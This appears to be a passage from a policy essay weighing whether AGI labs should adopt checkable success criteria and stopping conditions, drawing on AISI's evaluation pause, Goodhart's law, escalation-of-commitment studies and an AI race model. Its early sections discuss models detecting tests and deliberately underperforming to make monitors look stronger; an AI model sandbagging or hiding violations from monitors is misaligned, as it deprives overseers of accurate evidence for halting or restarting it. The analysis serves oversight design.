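AISI set itself this kind of condition after the July incident. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and said that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time, and review how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made the changes and was resuming most of its evaluation work, about two months after it disclosed the incident. These conditions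 were more concrete than OpenAI's request for "more evidence of alignment" because an inspector could see whether real-time monitoring was running, although AISI still judged for itself whether the controls were tight enough.

The monitoring limit also holds up fairly well. Testers tell the model to hide what it does, so they can measure its ability to avoid detection even if it doesn't believe the violation is real. But a model might deliberately do badly to make the monitors look better than they are. The project limit is the least affected, because a calendar and audited accounts work the same way whatever the model suspects, though a model could also deliberately underperform on the research problems.

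The conduct limit's restart condition is the most vulnerable part, because the lab can't observe how a halted model behaves in ordinary use and has to rely on tests, which the model may detect. Restarting in stages could reduce this problem. After 30,000 clean test tasks, the institute could let the model do real work on isolated computers with no internet connection and no way to change the monitoring software. The institute would restore wider access only after a further 30,000 real tasks without a violation. The model might still treat this work as a test, but the lab would at least be checking it on the work it was built to do.

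## The argument for explicit criteria and the objections to each premise

A lab could write conditions like these for its next training run. Whether it ought to is a separate question, and the case for doing so depends on four premises:

1. Programs that put the public at risk should answer for their aims.
2. No one can answer for an aim that nobody can check.
3. People can write checkable criteria for AGI work without ruining it.
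4. Labs would keep to those criteria even when keeping them is costly.

If the first two premises are true, labs owe the public checkable criteria. The other two concern whether asking for them would do any good. If a critic shows only that labs would break their promises, that is a reason to enforce the promises rather than a reason not to ask for them.

A premise can also hold for one kind of criterion and fail for another. "The model has reached AGI" and "an agent has broken into a hospital's computers" are both results that someone could name in advance, but few of the objections apply equally to both.

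### What a private company owes the public

One objection is that frontier labs, like other businesses, owe the public only lawful conduct. A bakery has to keep its kitchen clean, pay its taxes and describe its bread honestly, but it doesn't have to tell the town what it hopes to achieve, even if the owner wants to put every other bakery out of business by legal means. On this view, a lab's mission to benefit humanity is a slogan that customers can believe or ignore.

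This objection has some merit. A government that can require every company to state its purpose can also start to disapprove of purposes, and many good researchers could not say where their work is going.

The main reply is that AGI programs could cause harm on a larger scale than ordinary businesses. A careless bakery can make its customers ill, but OpenAI's safety framework is meant to prevent events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, most of whom may never have bought anything from OpenAI. People who bear a risk they did not choose can reasonably ask what it is for. Drug regulators ask this too, because a drug that damages the liver of one patient in a thousand may be acceptable for lung cancer but not for hay fever. They can't judge the risk until the company says which disease the drug treats and shows that it works.

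A critic can object that the public needs a limit on danger rather than a success criterion, because nobody needs to know the aim if the risk is tiny, and no aim will excuse an intolerable risk. But some risks are tolerable only because the expected benefit is large. Labs often defend their work in these terms, and a lab that does so makes the benefit a matter of public concern.

Charitable status gives a further reason for explicit criteria, though only for OpenAI, whose business a nonprofit controls. A charity receives donations and tax advantages because it promises to pursue a purpose. A duty based on charitable status would not apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the general case for explicit criteria has to rest mainly on the argument from risk.

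### Answering for conduct or results instead

Governments could regulate labs through rules for conduct and liability for harm, without requiring them to state their goals. Drivers are already regulated this way. Police check a driver's speed and licence, and she has to pay for a fence if she knocks it down, but she doesn't have to tell them where she is going. California's suit against OpenAI already takes this approach.

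This objection does not strictly refute the second premise, because nobody can blame the driver for failing to arrive if she never names a destination. But it shows that people can hold a lab to account for many things without checking whether it has achieved its aim.

Liability is least useful for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. OpenAI is worth about $800 billion. If one of its models caused $2 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most 40% of their losses, even if a court gave them the whole company. OpenAI's shareholders would lose no more from that accident than from one that did $800 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The law needs rules for such risks that apply before anyone is hurt.

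AGI programs can be regulated through rules for conduct, but this is a poor argument against stopping conditions, because a rule for dangerous work usually has to say when the work must stop. For example, a building site may require crane operators to stop lifting when the wind passes a certain speed.

It is a better argument against requiring success criteria. An inspector can measure the wind without knowing what the building is for. The aim matters when someone asks for special treatment because of it. If the driver wants the police to let her speed because her passenger needs a hospital, they can ask which hospital. Similarly, a lab that wants public money or extra tolerance for risk because it is building AGI should say what would count as achieving it. If the lab asks for neither, good rules for conduct may be enough.

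### The robots that did better without a goal

The premise that criteria won't ruin the work faces an objection from computer science. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried to produce simulated robots that could navigate a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm created many networks, kept the ones with the best scores and varied them to make new ones.

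The researchers compared three ways of choosing which networks to keep. Objective search gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the goal. Novelty search ignored the goal and gave a higher score for finishing far from where other robots had finished. As a control, they also scored robots at random.

The mazes had dead ends close to the goal. Objective search gave a robot in one of these dead ends a good score, although the robot could reach the goal only by turning round and moving away from it.

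| | Objective search | Novelty search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average number of robots tested | 56,334 | 18,274 | Not reported |
| Hard maze, runs that succeeded | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random.

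Stanley and Lehman later applied the idea to research and invention in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argued that the steps toward an ambitious invention often look nothing like it. The first electronic computers, for example, depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes. A sponsor in 1900 who wanted a computer and paid only for work that resembled one would probably have ended up with better mechanical calculators.

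If this is right, an AGI program that has to show each year that it is closer to AGI could spend all its money on a dead end. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint about the long neglect of deep learning.

The bottom row of the table gives some reason for caution. With two outer walls removed, robots could earn high scores by wandering in new directions outside the maze, and novelty search did not do significantly better than objective search. Research also has few boundaries, so rewarding novelty there may have the same problem. Someone also had to define "novel" as finishing in a new place, which helps when the task is to reach a particular place. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is no panacea.

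More importantly, the researchers still used a success criterion. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal, and they had to check every robot against this test to know when to stop searching. They only stopped grading each attempt by how close it came. Their results are therefore evidence against judging early work by its resemblance to the final aim, which is a problem for phase gates and for DARPA's mid-term "exams". A lab could still write down its final exam today and let its researchers explore freely until they take it.

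A limit on danger interferes with exploration even less. A lab whose agents may not break into other people's computers can still try any training method that avoids this. Some limits do rule out whole lines of research, and all of them slow work down. Novelty search could try tens of thousands of robots without hurting anyone because the robots were simulated. But a lab that tries things just because they are new will sometimes try dangerous ones, so free exploration makes a danger limit more useful.

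### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a council judges its road crews by how many potholes they fill. At first the number is a fair guide to the state of the roads. Then the crews notice that they can fill thirty shallow holes in the time it takes to fill five deep ones. They switch to shallow holes, so the count goes up sixfold while the deep holes that break axles remain unfilled.

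AI developers have tailored their work to benchmarks before. Martin Marietta, for example, met its benchmarks for DARPA's robotic vehicle with as little new technology as possible. If a lab's reputation or income depended on a published AGI test, its staff would train models for that test, and the score would rise faster than the abilities it was supposed to measure. Keeping the tasks secret would help, especially if outside examiners replaced them often.

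When a criterion sets a danger limit, the lab wants its model to score low. It could train the model until violations no longer appeared in tests, without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Kaplan's worry that labs could make their models look weaker on a perplexity test is the same problem.

Labs probably game success criteria more often than danger limits, because they gain from every extra point on a success test but have little reason to cheat on a danger limit until a model comes close to it. A trigger based on a real incident, such as a break-in at a hospital, is also hard to manipulate. But gaming a danger limit does more harm, because the lab may keep training a model it should have stopped, rather than just making a false claim of success.

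### Goals that work too well

Management researchers have argued for years about how much damage targets do. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman, argues that managers set specific, difficult goals far too freely. The side effects it lists include neglecting whatever the goal leaves out, taking excessive risks, cheating and learning less.

One of their examples is the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and was ready for the 1970 market. Managers met the goal partly by signing off on safety checks that nobody had done. The fuel tank turned out to be prone to catching fire in rear-end collisions.

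Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the leading theory of goal-setting, replied the same year with "Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?" They accused Ordóñez and her co-authors of relying on anecdotes and misrepresenting the research. Hundreds of studies had found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. Locke and Latham accepted that goals can go wrong, but said researchers already knew most of the pitfalls and how to avoid them.

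Locke and Latham have the stronger evidence on average performance, but average gains in output reveal little about the risk of rare disasters like the Ford Pinto. The two camps also agree on more than their tone suggests. Locke and Latham had already written that a performance target can get in the way on a complex and unfamiliar task, and that people do better with a goal about what to learn. AGI research is extremely complex and unfamiliar, so a lab might do better to ask a team to compare ten ways of preventing violations than to demand that it halve the violation rate by June.

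Ford's goal was checkable: it specified the weight, the price and the year. But it included no condition for stopping the launch. The case is a warning about success criteria, especially ones with deadlines, and also an argument for setting a danger limit alongside them.

The third premise holds up fairly well for stopping conditions. For success criteria, its strength depends on which aim a lab chooses and how often anyone measures progress toward it. A final test for a narrow aim, such as automating research, need not do much harm, but a yearly target for "closeness to AGI" could easily do a lot.

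### Whether managers stop when they should

The last premise holds only if people will give up work they have already paid for. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked business students to play the finance chief of a struggling company and give $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions. They then read about the company's next five years. Half learned that the division they chose was doing badly, and half that it was doing well. They could then split another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

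Students who received bad news gave 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, to the division they had originally chosen, while those who received good news gave theirs 46%, or about $9.2 million. The effect was weaker among students who had read that somebody else made the first choice. Researchers call this tendency to invest more after a failure escalation of commitment. If lab managers share it, they may respond to a failed test by asking for a bigger training run.

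Later results are much less consistent. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, those given bad news reinvested 54.1% on average and those given good news about 55.2%. In five of the seven comparisons, the students given good news reinvested more, which is the opposite of escalation. The paper also cites a direct replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people given bad news reinvested only 46%.

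Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish, also with 365 people. Participants put somewhat more money into the successful project, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021). Their participants did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the original investment.

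So escalation seems to happen under some conditions, but Staw's figures don't establish a law of human nature. Escalation also isn't always a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division deserved the money, so there was a good case for funding either one. DARPA doubled its prize after every vehicle failed in its first desert race, and five vehicles finished the second race.

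Research on preventing escalation is more useful here. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies in experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias toward sticking with failing new products. Neither better information nor a stopping rule that the executives wrote themselves and committed to at launch helped much. The most effective remedies were giving them a ready-made rule and bringing in a new person to make the decision.

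Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organisation instead of students in a controlled setting. They found conditional support for separating the people who start a project from those who decide whether it continues.

These results raise doubts about today's safety frameworks, in which a lab writes its own rule and its own leaders apply it. A similar arrangement did little to help the executives. A failing product is not the same as a dangerous model, and a few experiments can't settle how a lab's board would behave. But the results suggest that having someone other than the lab's leaders apply the rule would help more than making the lab's promises more detailed.

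### The cost of stopping while rivals continue

A manager with flawless judgement might still carry on because a rival would otherwise win. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into a simple mathematical model. (This is a different Armstrong from the one who repeated Staw's experiment.)

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds advanced AI first. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

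Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a lead of Δ, a safety level of s for the leader and an enmity of e. The trailing team can win only if it lowers its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, the leader's victory is worth s(1 − e) to it. It will overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore can't afford a safety level above Δ/e, unless its lead is so large that it can be completely safe and still win. The chance of disaster works out as follows:

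| Leader's advantage | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

A close race between bitter rivals is the worst case. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1, enmity is 1, and the leader has firmly promised to keep its safety level at 0.9. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.8. The promise cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to about 20%, but the leader loses. This partly contradicts Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe, although the benefit depends on there being only one serious rival. If a third lab is close behind the second, those two will race each other and most of the safety will disappear.

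If someone could hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10% and the leader would still win. In the model, a leading lab therefore has good reason to want a shared minimum, because it could be careful without losing the race.

The model is very simple and assumes that caution always slows a team down, that the first team wins everything, and that a team can set its level of safety as a single number. OpenAI remained competitive after its pauses in 2026. Still, the model explains why labs more readily keep promises that delay them by a few weeks than promises that could lose them the lead.

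Defenders of criteria can reply with binding rules, outside judges and shared limits, each of which addresses a different weakness. A law can penalize a lab for abandoning a promise, though someone outside the lab should set the threshold. An outside judge helps with escalation because the judge has no past decision to defend. A shared limit helps with the race. None of these makes the fourth premise true as stated, but they replace it with the weaker premise that labs will keep to a burdensome criterion if others can force them to and their rivals must do the same.

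### Does a success criterion give rivals a finish line?

A success criterion might also make the race worse. Nobody can say who is winning when the goal is as vague as "build AGI", but with an exact test and published scores, every lab would know how far behind it was. In the race model, danger generally grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that is unsure of its position has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum. A clear goal can also attract many competitors, as it did in 2005, when 195 teams entered DARPA's driverless car race.

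DARPA also offered $2 million, though, and wanted many teams to compete. The consequences of meeting a criterion probably matter more than how precisely it is defined. Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, a verified claim of AGI would have been worth a great deal of money to OpenAI. If meeting the criterion instead brought in outside examiners and required the lab to stop until they had finished, no lab would have a reason to race to meet it. Labs would have a reason to deny that they had met it, so again they should not decide.

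The labs are already racing. They can see one another's products, hire one another's staff and compete for the same investors, so an official definition would add only a little to what they know. A judge could limit even that by publishing the test but keeping the labs' running scores confidential, though outsiders then couldn't follow progress for themselves.

An AGI criterion could require the system to pass a long test of its conduct as well as complete its research problems, just as Kennedy's goal required the astronaut to come back alive. Rivals might still race to meet the criterion, but a lab that skipped the safety work would not meet it.

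A danger limit creates much less of a problem, since nobody is rewarded for reaching one first. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach its Critical threshold is a small exception, because the company was also telling customers how powerful the model was.

### Which premises survive

| Premise | For a success criterion | For a stopping condition |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that put the public at risk should answer for their aims | Holds if the lab uses its aim to justify risks or ask for support | Holds |
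| No one can answer for an aim that nobody can check | Holds, but rules for conduct can do much of the work instead | Holds, and rules for conduct need stopping conditions of their own |
| People can write checkable criteria without ruining the work | Doubtful for AGI itself and for yearly targets, plausible for a narrow final test | Mostly holds, at some cost in time |
| Labs would keep to the criteria when it is costly | Doubtful if a lab can declare success, or deny it, whenever that suits its interests | Fails for long halts that a lab promises and judges alone; plausible with an outside judge and a limit that rivals share |

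The right-hand column is mainly about danger. A limit on money or time, which ends a project that has failed, is at least as easy to check, but the objection about discovery applies to it more strongly. A strict limit in the 1980s might well have ended work on neural networks, which took decades to produce useful results. Escalation of commitment also matters most for this kind of limit.
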